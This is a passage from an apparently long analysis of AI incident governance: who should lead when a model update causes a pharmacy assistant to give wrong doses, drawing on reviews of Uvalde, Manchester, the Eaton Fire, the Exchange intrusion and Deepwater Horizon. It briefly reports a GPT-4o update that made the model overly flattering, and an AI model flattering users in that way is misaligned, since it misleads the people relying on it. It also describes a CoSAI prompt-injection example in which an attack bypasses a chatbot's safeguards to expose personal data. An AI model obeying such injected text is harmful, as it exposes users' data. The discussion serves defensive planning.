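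Two tools support the principles. The first responders report to their control rooms in a common format called METHANE, which covers whether they have declared a major incident, the exact location, the type of incident, the hazards, the access routes, the number of casualties and the emergency services needed. Commanders then use a joint decision model, a cycle they repeat as the situation changes. They gather information, assess the risks and set a working strategy, consider their powers and policies, identify options, and act and review the results.

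JESIP requires less of its members than unified command does. The provider, deployer and customer could adopt a common first report and a joint decision cycle while each kept control of its own engineers, and their lawyers would have few objections. But the lead organisation cannot command the others, so the provider could still refuse to roll back its model. Even emergency services that had adopted JESIP's principles failed to work together properly after the Manchester Arena bombing in 2017.

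### When the system works

The best-known academic criticism of ICS is Buck, Trainor and Aguirre's *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006). They studied how ICS was used in nine disasters to which FEMA sent urban search-and-rescue teams, and concluded that it is a partial solution. It worked best when the people using it already formed a community, when the demands were routine for them, and when few new groups and ways of working emerged during the disaster. They saw ICS as a way for organisations to coordinate, rather than as a single bureaucracy that anyone could set up anywhere. They predicted that the federal government's attempt to use ICS as a comprehensive principle of disaster management would probably not succeed as intended.

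This fits the system's history, since California's fire agencies fight similar fires together every year. Their commanders know each other, have taken the same courses and get many chances to correct mistakes. Someone who learned the same organisation chart from an online course and has never met the other commanders has much less shared experience to rely on. However, the study looked only at disasters where responders used ICS, so it cannot show whether they would have done better or worse without it.

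Moynihan's *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* (2007) also examined when ICS succeeds, since it had worked well in forest fires but seemingly failed after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. A later article from the same research, *The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (2009), compared five crises and found that a formal hierarchy did not remove the difficulties of working in a network. Each additional member made coordination harder, organisations still contested one another's authority, and commanders needed trust as well as formal control.

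Moynihan also noted that none of the official reviews after Katrina questioned the basic wisdom of ICS. This is weak support for the system, because ICS was already federal policy and the reviewers may have asked only how well officials had followed it, not whether it suited a disaster of that size.

Defenders reply that agencies often fail to use the system as its designers intended. According to *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* (2015), later revisions simplified ICS in several areas and let critical management functions decline. On this view, critics of recent responses have been judging a weakened version. Terwilliger likewise urges agencies to use ICS as intended and to stop adjusting it for supposed local differences. This argument is probably partly right, but it is hard to test because defenders can blame almost any failure on responders misapplying the system.

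Another reply is that critics exaggerate how rigid ICS is. Chang compared two official documents and three online courses with interviews of people who had used the system. The official material described a fixed hierarchy with room to adapt, and the interviewees had used the system more flexibly than its organisation chart suggests. They made different choices, for example, about when to form a unified command and how many people one supervisor should manage. Chang also cites Bigley and Roberts (2001), who studied fire departments and found that the hierarchy could be adjusted, which made it reliable in complex emergencies.

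Practitioners also tend to view ICS favourably. Cole (2000), in *The Incident Command System*, gathered the views of experienced California users after 25 years of its use. By Chang's account, they thought the clear hierarchy, shared terms, expandable structure, written plan and limits on each supervisor's workload had all contributed greatly to coordination. But these users worked in the state where ICS began and on the kind of emergency it was built for, so people who rarely use it may not share their approval.

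Both sides attribute much of the difference between success and failure to the people and their preparation. Researchers have less evidence on how much the structure itself contributes. Chang recommends comparing emergencies of the same scale in which responders made different choices, which would help separate the effect of the structure from that of the people and their preparation.

None of this research concerns AI companies, so the lessons for them are uncertain. Their main disadvantage is that a model provider's engineers and a pharmacy chain's managers have probably never met, and a dangerous model update is not routine for the chain. Their advantages are that the pharmacy case has three main parties rather than sixty, and each company knows who the others are before an incident.

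## What official reviews found when joint responses failed

After a disaster, governments often commission an after-action report, which reviews what responders did and what should change. Reviewers can usually interview the commanders and read their messages, which outsiders have rarely been able to do after an AI incident. Official reviews of five emergencies since 2010 describe four ways a joint response can fail. During the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, nobody took command. After the Manchester Arena bombing, each emergency service ran its own response. Commanders at a Los Angeles wildfire lacked information they needed, as did government agencies whose Microsoft email accounts had been hacked. During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the company working to close the leaking well had its own interests to protect.

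### Uvalde: nobody took command

On May 24, 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School. Officers confronted and killed him 77 minutes after the first police arrived, according to American School & University's *Uvalde Review* (2024). Katie Couric Media's *Key Takeaways From the Department of Justice’s Uvalde Report* reports that 376 officers were present that day, including city police, state police and US Border Patrol agents.

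The school district's plan put its police chief, Pete Arredondo, in command, according to the Texas House committee that investigated the shooting. The main federal account, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Critical Incident Review* (2024), concluded that Arredondo was in practice the incident commander but "did not provide appropriate leadership, command, and control", as quoted in WHYY's *Justice Department report finds ‘critical failures’ in response to Uvalde attack*. Arredondo set up no command structure and did not direct officers into the classrooms where the gunman was. Officers meanwhile spent 43 minutes evacuating the building.

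No one else took charge. The reviewers criticised the city's acting police chief for giving too little guidance and found that the county sheriff had no training in incident command. Officials acted with "no urgency" in establishing a command post, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘Cascading failures’* (2024). The Texas committee believed that a command post "could have transformed chaos into order", because someone there could have assigned tasks and passed on information (quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ releases scathing report detailing the Uvalde school shooting*).

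In the pharmacy case, the pharmacy chain could similarly report the wrong doses and wait for its supplier. The software company could then wait for the model provider to confirm a fault, while the provider treats the report as a question about another company's product. A contract that names a lead party would help, but Uvalde's plan also named a leader, so the companies would also have to agree when the role begins and who takes over if the named person does not act.

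A commander from another agency could have taken over at Uvalde, whereas a pharmacy manager cannot restore another company's model. The pharmacy chain can still switch off the assistant without waiting for someone to take charge.

### Manchester: each service ran its own response

On May 22, 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people and injured more than 1,000 at the end of a concert in Manchester. Under JESIP, police, fire and ambulance commanders should have met near the scene. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), chaired by Sir John Saunders, examined why they did not and devoted the second volume of its report to the emergency response.

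The first police commander was Inspector Dale Sexton, the duty officer for the whole force. According to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* (2022), Saunders found that Sexton soon had too much to do. His workload affected who received information, what resources were available and what other commanders decided. Sexton also failed to declare a major incident, and more senior police commanders took more than two hours to correct the mistake.

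Sexton declared Operation Plato, the code name for the response to a suspected roaming terrorist attack, but did not tell the other services. Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing* reports that the services also had no shared meeting point, joint radio channel or forward command post. Officials gave conflicting information about where to meet, according to The Conversation.

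IQ Magazine's *Manchester attack report slams emergency response* notes that firefighters reached the arena two hours after the explosion. Only one paramedic was present in the first 44 minutes. IFSEC Global reports that this paramedic thought the area was relatively safe, but the firefighters who might have acted on that judgement were waiting elsewhere. Saunders concluded that the police failed to establish proper command from the outset, which undermined the joint response, and that some of the night's failures had "serious and fatal consequences".

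The inquiry is weak evidence against JESIP's principles, since the commanders never carried out the first one. It does suggest that a loose arrangement is fragile if it depends on overloaded people remembering to contact each other. Some later changes rely less on memory. According to Professional Security, the services now have a permanent shared radio channel and place a liaison officer with police command.

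In an AI incident, parallel commands would probably mean three separate chat channels, each with its own severity rating. The software company might declare an emergency while the provider's support staff still considered the same fault routine. The response to the Drift theft looked much like this from outside. Each company could also face Sexton's problem if one on-call engineer had to judge the severity, warn customers, call the lawyers and look for the fault.

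The companies have an advantage over the emergency services because they can easily set up a shared channel months before an incident, so their staff do not need to find each other during one. But they also have commercial secrets to keep from each other, which Manchester's services did not, and a provider's engineers may not know how much their contract allows them to tell a pharmacy chain.

### Los Angeles: a unified command that could not see the fire

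In January 2025, hurricane-force winds drove several fires through Los Angeles County. The two worst, the Eaton and Palisades fires, killed 31 people and destroyed more than 16,000 structures. LAist reported that 18 of the 19 people who died in the Eaton Fire were in Altadena west of Lake Avenue. Residents there received their first evacuation order at 3:25 a.m., about nine hours after the fire began.

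The Eaton Fire response had a working unified command, unlike the responses at Uvalde and Manchester. Its members decided which zones to evacuate and told a representative of the county's Office of Emergency Management, who relayed the zones to staff at the county's emergency operations centre. Those staff sent the alerts. However, the McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), which the county's supervisors commissioned, found the county's policies "unclear and contradictory" on who had authority to decide on evacuations.

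The wind grounded all aircraft by 6:45 p.m., within half an hour of their mobilisation, so the commanders lost their aerial view of the fire. Extracts from the review that Los Angeles County published give the later sequence. The first building fire that investigators could confirm west of Lake Avenue was burning at 12:55 a.m. At 2:18 a.m. firefighters reported by radio that the front seemed to be moving west through the foothills. The commanders heard this and began choosing more zones to evacuate. They passed on their decision at about 3:00 a.m., and the alert went out 25 minutes later. The main fire front crossed Lake Avenue after 5:00 a.m.

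The fire department later asked for a second investigation of this period. Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026) concluded that the commanders were not at fault for not requesting evacuations sooner, because they had been "blind" to the fire's movements and acted once they knew it was moving west. The McChrystal Group had found a series of weaknesses in decision authority, procedures and resources rather than a single point of failure. Both conclusions could be right, since the commanders may have made reasonable decisions with the information they had while the county failed to get them better information.

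Citygate's conclusion depends partly on judging the order by when the fire's main front arrived. The order came more than an hour and a half before the front, but a building in the area had been burning two and a half hours before the order. *Report criticizes L.A. County wildfire response* (Jarvie, 2025) found from emergency call logs that dispatchers had also received at least 14 reports of fire there. Some of those reports may have been wrong, because the county says none of the locations in the earliest calls match buildings in the state's damage records. The commanders therefore needed both more reports and someone to collect and check them. Citygate recommends assigning a specialist to do only this work from the start of any very dangerous fire.

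A company leading an AI response would have the same need. Wrong doses might first appear as a single complaint at each of a dozen pharmacies, and some of those complaints might be mistaken. An engineer who is also repairing the assistant is unlikely to notice the pattern. A decision to withdraw the assistant could also be delayed if it has to pass from the software company to the chain's head office, then to regional managers and finally to the pharmacies.

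The comparison is weaker on why the information was missing. In Los Angeles, nobody had a live view of the whole fire, and better cooperation alone could not have provided one. In an AI incident, the missing facts are more likely to already be in another company's records. The leader then needs access to those records more than it needs new equipment, as several governments found in 2023.

### Exchange Online: the supplier held the evidence

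In May and June 2023, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The group had stolen a Microsoft signing key, which it could use to forge the digital passes that let users into Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, examined both the break-in and the response in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

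No organisation commanded the whole response. Microsoft followed its own incident plan, and each affected organisation ran its own investigation with help from government specialists. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was a central point for sharing information among federal agencies, companies and victims.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 15–16, 2023 | State Department staff notice unusual access to mailboxes and contact Microsoft |
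| June 19 | State confirms that intruders have read mail in six accounts; Microsoft notifies a British victim |
| June 23 | Microsoft tells the US Commerce Department that it is also a victim |
| June 24 | Microsoft revokes the stolen key |
| June 26–27 | Microsoft discovers the forged passes and gives the incident its highest urgency rating |
| July 10 | Microsoft gives the FBI a list of affected accounts |
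| July 11 | Microsoft describes the break-in publicly and names Commerce as a victim without warning it first |
| September 6 | Microsoft publishes a probable explanation of how the key was stolen |
| March 12, 2024 | Microsoft corrects that explanation |

The State Department, a customer, discovered a break-in that Microsoft had missed. It could do so because it had paid for a premium licence that included a detailed log of mailbox access, and because its staff had written their own rule to flag odd patterns in that log. Earlier alerts had been false alarms, but the staff investigated the new ones anyway.

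Commerce did not have the premium licence. Microsoft switched on the detailed log after the break-in, but could not supply past records because it had never collected them for Commerce. Microsoft also shared only parts of its internal logs. Its first reports dated the theft from Commerce to June 21, but logs it provided later showed access on June 6. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the incomplete data limited Commerce's ability to assess the damage.

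Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had used ordinary methods, such as infected devices or stolen passwords, and this misled others too. On its advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suspected that the hackers were stealing digital passes from phones and other devices. It spent two days gathering as many of the victims' devices as it could, but they were not the source. The British responders also had to choose between disabling the compromised systems and leaving them running to learn more about the attack, a dilemma that AI companies would recognise.

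Microsoft also delayed contacting CISA because it did not yet know the cause, and gave detailed briefings only after CISA approached the company with its own findings. The Board recommended that cloud providers tell customers and agencies early what they know and do not know. It also wanted providers to connect different groups of victims so that each group would not repeat the same investigation.

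Some victims took Microsoft's direct warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought an email asking him to change his password looked suspicious, so he changed it without using the link. The FBI told him a month later that intruders had been in his account. Microsoft could not freely ask the government to help find victims, because laws and contracts limited what it could disclose about them without their consent.

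Of the five cases, this is the closest to the pharmacy case, because the customer noticed the harm while the supplier controlled the faulty component and most of the records. A pharmacy chain would have to find out before an incident which logs exist, who keeps them and for how long. The Board wanted cloud providers to keep records of all access to customers' business data for at least six months and to give customers those records at no extra charge. For an AI product, the logs would also need to contain the model version, the application's instructions and the answers.

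Even the supplier may not have the evidence needed to explain an incident. Microsoft investigated 46 theories about how the hackers had obtained the key and still did not know by the end of the Board's review. It did not have the logs that might have shown how they got it.

A pharmacy chain would be in a harder position than the State Department. State had specialist analysts and help from the FBI, CISA and the National Security Agency, which few private customers could expect. Its analysts also had a technical signal to look for, whereas a wrong dose can look like any other answer in a log. The pharmacy case also involves a separate application deployer, which could delay a warning or cause a fault of its own. In the State Department case, Microsoft supplied the finished email service directly.

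### Deepwater Horizon: the company responsible had the expertise

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started an oil spill that lasted almost three months. Formally, the Coast Guard's coordinator, and later a National Incident Commander, had authority over the response, and the oil company BP was only one member of the unified command.

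That authority was hard to use because the government knew little about closing a deepwater well. Staff of the presidential commission that investigated the spill found that the federal government was unprepared to supervise the work meaningfully. According to Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010), the agency that regulated offshore drilling had at most four or five employees in Houston to oversee BP's efforts, one of whom compared the experience to standing in a hurricane. BP was also unprepared, because its only tested method was to drill a relief well, which takes a long time.

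In passages quoted by Grist (2010), the commission also acknowledged that BP shared the public's interest in stopping the oil quickly, but warned that their interests could differ on other matters. For example, a company has a reason to prefer a low estimate of a spill's size, because penalties under the Clean Water Act can rise with each barrel spilled.

BP also paid state and local governments directly for response costs, outside the unified command. The commission thought this gave those governments reason to believe BP controlled the response. Many members of the public, and officials at every level of government, did not understand or accept that the law gave BP any role. Some state and local officials resisted federal direction. So the public could doubt who was in charge even though the law was clear.

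Microsoft had a similar conflict in 2023, although it was not leading the victims' investigations. On September 6 it published a blog post saying that the hackers had most likely found the signing key in a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when a program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board this in November but did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions.

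Microsoft called the errors "not material," but the Board disagreed. Customers who believed that Microsoft had found and fixed the cause could not properly judge whether its service was safe. When the Board asked Microsoft about its plans to update the post, the company cited legal privilege. The Board's account does not prove that Microsoft left the post uncorrected to protect itself, but the company had less reason to want a quick correction than its customers did.

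In the pharmacy case, the model provider would be in a similar position to BP. The others would depend on its expertise, and it would want the wrong doses to stop as much as anyone. But its interests might differ from the patients' over how many people the fault affected, when its staff first knew, and whether its update was the cause. If the provider also offered refunds directly to pharmacy chains, the chains might start taking instructions from it and bypass the software company.

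But the other two companies would also have conflicts of interest if either led instead of the provider. The software company may have written faulty instructions and would then benefit from blaming the model. The pharmacy chain may want to play down how many patients its staff failed to warn. A public official would be more independent, but one without technical staff might do little better than the regulators in Houston did.

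### The limits of after-action reports

These reviews cover disasters, so they cannot show how often joint command fails. In the two decades before Deepwater Horizon, US responders had handled tens of thousands of oil spills under the same national plan, and most did not lead to a presidential commission. Some successful responses may also have had an overloaded duty officer or unclear policies and succeeded by luck. Comparisons like those Chang recommends for ICS would help show which weaknesses matter most.

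The reviewers' task also affects what they find. The McChrystal Group described its work in Los Angeles as a learning tool, not an investigation or critique. Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports* says such reports are not meant to assign blame. This may encourage witnesses to speak openly, but it leaves questions about individual decisions for others to answer. The fire department requested the Citygate investigation into its own conduct to answer those questions. Citygate checked its findings against messages, radio traffic and satellite maps, so its conclusions deserve serious attention, but the department chose the subject while it was under criticism. The state's attorney general has opened a separate investigation.

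People's memories of a response can also be unreliable. A firefighter in the field recalled suggesting in a phone call shortly before midnight that the commanders evacuate the foothills from Altadena to La Cañada, which would have included the area west of Lake Avenue, but the commanders did not recall this. The McChrystal Group reported both accounts in September 2025. Citygate later found text messages sent minutes after the call that listed only two zones, both in Sierra Madre, on the other side of the fire.

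The McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) amends the paragraph to note that the messages "do not confirm" that the callers had discussed Altadena. The Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026) goes further and describes the messages as confirmation that the conversation was about Sierra Madre. The messages make that more likely, but they do not record everything said on the phone. This evidence, which concerned one of the most disputed moments of the fire, took 16 months to reach the public.

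Official chronologies can also contain errors. The Cyber Safety Review Board says Microsoft cancelled the stolen key on June 24 and discovered two days later that the hackers were using it. One of the dates may be wrong, or Microsoft may have cancelled the key before it understood the attack. Which explanation is right affects any estimate of how quickly a supplier can contain a fault once it has found the cause.

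### Why the same lessons return

ASIS International's *Manchester Inquiry* reports that many of the failures at the arena had already occurred in real emergencies or exercises. JESIP itself followed recommendations from the inquest into the 2005 London bombings. Greater Manchester Police has admitted that it did not act on lessons from earlier exercises that could have reduced the burden on the duty officer.

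In Los Angeles, a review of the 2018 Woolsey fire criticised poor awareness of the fire at the emergency operations centre, underused alerts and the lack of a single clear voice on evacuations. A county supervisor said the county had carried out 80% of the review's recommendations by 2022. Jarvie found that the report on the 2025 fires described many of the same problems. The county had made real changes, such as opening its emergency centre earlier and sending far more alerts, but the rules on who could order an evacuation were still unclear.

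Art Botterell, a former emergency services coordinator for California, told Jarvie that responsibility is spread among departments that each protect their territory and budget. Botterell thought reviewers tend to recommend moderate improvements within existing arrangements and blame most shortcomings on a lack of money. Kevin McGowan, who runs the county's Office of Emergency Management, argued instead that an overstretched staff coordinates badly. The office had 37 employees for a county of 10 million people, while New York City had more than 200 for 8.5 million. McGowan has an obvious interest in a larger budget, but the staffing figures support at least part of the argument.

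An analysis by psychologists in The Conversation looks at why reforms failed in practice in the Manchester response. It describes JESIP's changes as organisational: a shared doctrine, joint principles and a common decision model. An organisation can adopt all of these and still have commanders who do not speak to each other under pressure. That may be why a high share of completed recommendations is a poor guide to how the next response will go. Finding out whether people use a new procedure takes a realistic exercise, which is harder than counting copies of it.

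The county's latest progress report gives some support to Botterell's argument about territory. *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations* (Nicchitta, 2026) lists new training, a large exercise with several simultaneous incidents, and 44 additional posts for the emergency office. The fire department now issues a warning to neighbouring zones whenever it orders an evacuation, a change it could make on its own. The evacuation plan meant to settle the authority of the fire, sheriff's and emergency departments needs all three to agree. In August 2026, 19 months after the fires, it was still a draft under review by the department heads.

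## Deciding who should lead

The departments in Los Angeles at least serve the same county, but a model provider, an application deployer and an enterprise customer have no common superior to choose a leader for them, so they need to agree on one before an incident.

A lead party is the company that brings the others together to respond, maintains the shared plan and makes the decision if the companies cannot agree in time. It has only the powers that the others granted it beforehand, and it does not have to do all the work. Any of the three companies could lead, or they could form a unified command or ask an outside body to coordinate them. The table compares these five options for a product that runs on a provider's hosted model.

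| Criterion | Provider leads | Deployer leads | Customer leads | Unified command | Outside body coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop the harm | Can restore an old model or cut off access for every deployer | Can change or suspend its application | Can stop its own use | Members' combined powers, if each sends someone who can commit it | Usually has to ask the companies |
| Access to evidence | Model changes; faults across deployers | Fullest record of each answer | What happened to the people involved | Whatever members agree to share | Whatever the companies send |
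| Closeness to those affected | Farthest | In between | Closest | Close, if the customer has a seat | Distant |
| Legal duty (EU, December 2026) | Must report serious incidents if its model has systemic risk | AI Act duty depends on postponed rules | Data breach duties apply; AI Act duties postponed | Each member keeps its own | No duty to lead a joint response |
| Many customers affected | Can see and act across all of them | Covers only its own customers | Covers only itself | Gets crowded | Could connect separate groups of victims |
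| Staff capacity | Usually the largest, but every deployer needs it | Varies from a few people to hundreds | Often few AI specialists | Combined, but slower to assemble | Untested for this task |
| Conflict of interest | May blame the application | May blame the model | May play down its own failure to warn people | Members can check each other | Sells no product, but may have political aims |

### The case for each company

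The provider has the strongest technical controls. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists steps that a provider may need to take in a security incident, such as isolating the servers that answer requests, revoking access, returning to a known-safe version of the model and restricting what agents can do. A large provider may also have staff ready to take these steps. In answers published by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI described formal plans for AI safety incidents, with response leads and on-call staff from several departments. It had also rolled back a GPT-4o update that made the model overly flattering. This is OpenAI's own account, and it does not show how much of this capacity a small deployer could call on.

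The provider is much less able to judge the effects of a fault. THE Journal's *U.S. AI Task Force Tackles Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) points out that a provider's report of bad behaviour does not establish whether a particular company's product has the problem. That depends partly on how the company uses the model and what it allows the model to do. In the pharmacy case, the provider might know that its update made the model worse at arithmetic without knowing that anyone used the model to calculate doses.

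The deployer is in a useful position, even if it is small. In the pharmacy case, the deployer is the software company, and only it has a contract with both of the others. It can also suspend the assistant for every pharmacy that uses it. Its main weaknesses are that it may have few staff and a lot of money at stake, and that the provider's confidentiality terms may limit what it can share.

The customer has the strongest reason to act quickly because it deals with the people harmed. It usually cannot diagnose the fault, but not always. The US State Department found an intrusion that Microsoft had missed, and a hospital group with its own response team may be more capable than a software company with six employees. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) expects organisations that apply AI to arrange for human intervention, keep incident records and report operational risks back to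 developers. A customer can do all of this without leading the response.

A unified command solves the problem of divided power, but it takes time to form and has no procedure for breaking a tie. Sidhu and colleagues observe that no single organisation can see every possible sign of harm, because the signs are spread across providers, cloud companies and the developers who build on their models. This is a good reason to share evidence in every serious incident, but a weaker reason for joint command, because companies can share evidence while one of them leads.

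### CoSAI's Shared Responsibility Framework

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has announced a framework that tries to settle who is responsible for what. CoSAI (2026) observed that incident response often stalls because nobody has clear authority over detection, containment and repair across the companies involved. At least two model developers, Anthropic and Meta, contributed to the framework, as did Cisco and IBM.

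CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Each layer contains components, and each component should have exactly one company accountable for the result, though others may do or support some of the work.

CoSAI illustrates this with an example of prompt injection, an attack in which someone writes text that makes a model ignore its instructions. The attack gets past a chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud platform is accountable for keeping its customers' systems separate. The application developer is accountable for input checks and for controls on what the chatbot can reach. The organisation using the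 chatbot is accountable for deciding which data it may access and for maintaining incident response procedures.

That last duty is the closest CoSAI comes to choosing a leader. The framework also expects governance staff, whom it places mainly on the customer's side, to make sure that plans exist and that every layer has an accountable party. But maintaining a procedure does not by itself give a customer authority over its suppliers. CoSAI's suggested governance committee has a lead for each of the five layers, and the lead for the model layer is a vendor manager, presumably the customer's employee who deals with the provider.

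CoSAI offers only an example prompt for creating a command structure. In an appendix, it suggests giving the framework to a language model as instructions and then asking the model questions. In one example, the user describes the chatbot attack, asks who owns each stage of the response, and tells the model to "create an incident command structure with primary/support roles". CoSAI gives no sample answer. If the software company, the pharmacy chain and the model provider each ran the prompt, they could get three different structures, none of which would bind the other companies.

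CoSAI's framework gives an incident commander the authority to halt an AI agent within seconds of a safety violation, but it does not specify which company employs the commander. For the most autonomous agents, the framework departs from its own principle by having the application developer share accountability with the company that supplies the agent platform.

The framework is still useful in an incident. With a completed list of components and owners, the pharmacy chain would know whom to call about the model and whom to call about the database. CoSAI also recommends updating contracts to match the list and testing coordination with suppliers. The framework sets no penalty for a company that ignores its assigned duty, and leaves the consequences of a failure to laws, contracts and internal policy.

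### CoSAI's Incident Response Framework

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) is more practical but written mainly for a single organisation. Its sample table of roles makes the incident commander accountable for declaring an incident and taking a model offline. An engineer does the technical work, lawyers advise, and communications staff handle public statements. CoSAI tells readers to adapt the table to their own organisation.

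The table works if the organisation runs its own model, but an incident commander at the software company cannot take a hosted model offline. The framework also advises responders to copy the model's weights as evidence before containing an incident, which a deployer using the model through an API cannot do.

CoSAI covers the division of work between companies in one paragraph. It calls model developers, agent developers and API hosts "providers" and makes them responsible for the model's robustness, built-in safeguards and secure servers. It calls application developers and the organisations that use their products "consumers", who manage prompts, filtering, compliance and incident detection. The software company and the pharmacy chain are therefore both consumers, and the paragraph does not divide the work between them. In a separate list of lessons, CoSAI tells organisations to clarify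 who has authority to disable or roll back a system, but does not suggest who that should be.

CoSAI limited the framework to technical matters specific to AI and referred readers to existing guides, such as NIST's, for the rest. That was reasonable, but the NIST guide also assumes that one organisation is in charge. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, still listed response playbooks for different supply chain roles as something organisations could develop.

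### Why accountability does not settle who leads

CoSAI wants companies to ask which layer's controls failed and who owns the repair, instead of whose fault the incident is. These are better questions, but nobody can answer them until they have some idea of the cause.

When the first patients complain, the wrong doses could have at least three causes. The new model may be worse at arithmetic, the software company may have changed an instruction, or the pharmacy chain may have uploaded an outdated list of medicines. Each cause would make a different company accountable. If nobody leads until the companies find the cause, patients will keep receiving wrong doses.

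Sometimes no single component is faulty. Suppose the software company told the model to "give the standard adult dose unless the patient's record suggests otherwise". The old model checked the patient's age and weight. The new one follows instructions more literally and checks only for a written warning in the record. The assistant would be dangerous even though the provider could show that its model now follows instructions better and the software company could show that it changed nothing.

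Linking leadership to accountability also discourages companies from leading, because agreeing to lead then looks like admitting fault, and a cautious lawyer would advise against it. The company that leads may also settle too early on an explanation that suits it. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an informal proposal offered for criticism, makes preserving evidence the first priority, before a preferred explanation becomes the official account.

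The companies therefore need to choose a leader using facts they can establish early. They can usually find out within an hour or two how many applications show the fault and which companies can stop it. Finding the cause may take weeks, as it did when Anthropic investigated its faults in 2025.

### Proposals for an outside coordinator

Cybersecurity has long used neutral coordinators, who help parties reach agreement but do not give them orders. When a researcher finds a flaw in a company's software, the researcher and the company may disagree about when to publish it and how much detail to give. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that an experienced and relatively neutral third party can often reduce the animosity in such disputes.

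AI researchers have proposed extending this system. One AI flaw may affect several models or providers, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), and the existing system has no precedent for many cases specific to machine learning. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests coordination centres that sort reports by subject and send them to subscribers. Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report about its Llama 3.3 model. If deployers could subscribe too, the software company might learn that another company's application had started giving wrong doses, even if the provider had not yet noticed.

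Other proposals give the government a larger part. Under *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), a provider would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident that threatens national security, and the agency would coordinate emergency containment where appropriate. The agency could later demand information and require all relevant providers to improve their safety and security procedures.

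*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes the most detailed design, which borrows from bank regulation. AI companies and outside researchers would send reports to a government clearinghouse, which would rank them by severity and pass them to working groups on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have prepared responses, such as revoking access or isolating a network. The clearinghouse could also notice that the same attack had succeeded at two companies, which neither company could see alone. Mehta limits the proposal to systems that AI developers use internally, so it would have to be extended to cover the pharmacy assistant. It is also untested, although Mehta suggests exercises to measure how fast the groups sort reports and act on them.

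Industry could run a coordinating body instead. Chatham House (2026) recommends that AI developers build crisis coordination into existing industry bodies, since private companies hold most of the relevant data. One candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, a group founded by large AI developers that has published a brief on information sharing, incident reporting and incident response (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). A group run by providers would need to admit deployers and customers before it could fairly coordinate the response to an incident like the pharmacy's.

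Mengesha (2026) explains why companies may not build such arrangements on their own. Each company pays for its own preparations, but the benefits are spread across everyone who depends on AI, so each has a reason to spend too little. Mengesha proposes that companies exchange their response plans in advance, including which warnings they watch for and how they decide to act on them. The three companies in the pharmacy case could do this without waiting for a new institution.

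### What exists in the United States

The US has set up a body to coordinate work on a related problem, flaws in software. An executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury to create an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the help of two security agencies. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the clearinghouse, which companies join voluntarily, coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and sets priorities for fixing them. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported in July that the administration had set up a group in which AI developers and essential services share flaws found in their software. The pharmacy case would probably fall outside the group's work, because a wrong dose is not a software flaw of this kind.

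A separate White House task force discussed national reporting standards for AI developers on November 12 but announced no new duty to report, according to THE Journal. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported that the administration's framework for advanced models gave companies no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that models cause before their release. CISA, the agency that shared information among the victims of the 2023 Microsoft intrusion, has been absent from public discussions of the task force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that experts were concerned the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA. A report covered in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) calls for CISA to become the lead agency for protecting AI models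 and data centres.

### Objections to an outside coordinator

Without authority, a coordinator can only mediate. Mehta concedes that neither of the US agencies proposed for the clearinghouse has a mandate to collect AI incident reports or enforce a response. Congress could create that mandate, but Mehta warns that officials could then use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, force them to install hidden access or punish those that have fallen out of political favour. The proposed protections include legal limits on how officials use the data, court review and an expiry date on the coordinator's powers.

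Speed is a more pressing problem in the pharmacy case. An outside coordinator would have to learn how the assistant works before advising anyone, while the software company could switch the assistant off in minutes. A coordinator is more useful once the companies have contained the immediate harm and need to find out who else is at risk.

Confidentiality is difficult in any design. Mehta would exclude model weights, user data and commercially sensitive details from reports to the clearinghouse. That would reassure companies, but investigators of a wrong dose need to read the patient's question and the assistant's reply, which are user data. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, makes a related objection to a proposed federal incident database in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. Thierer argues that sweeping requirements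 would burden developers and deployers and lead to unnecessary data collection.

These objections count against an outside body leading the response to one faulty product, but less against one that passes on warnings and mediates disputes, particularly when the same fault appears in several providers' models. No company in the chain can lead the response to a shared fault, because each provider controls only its own model.

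### A conditional rule

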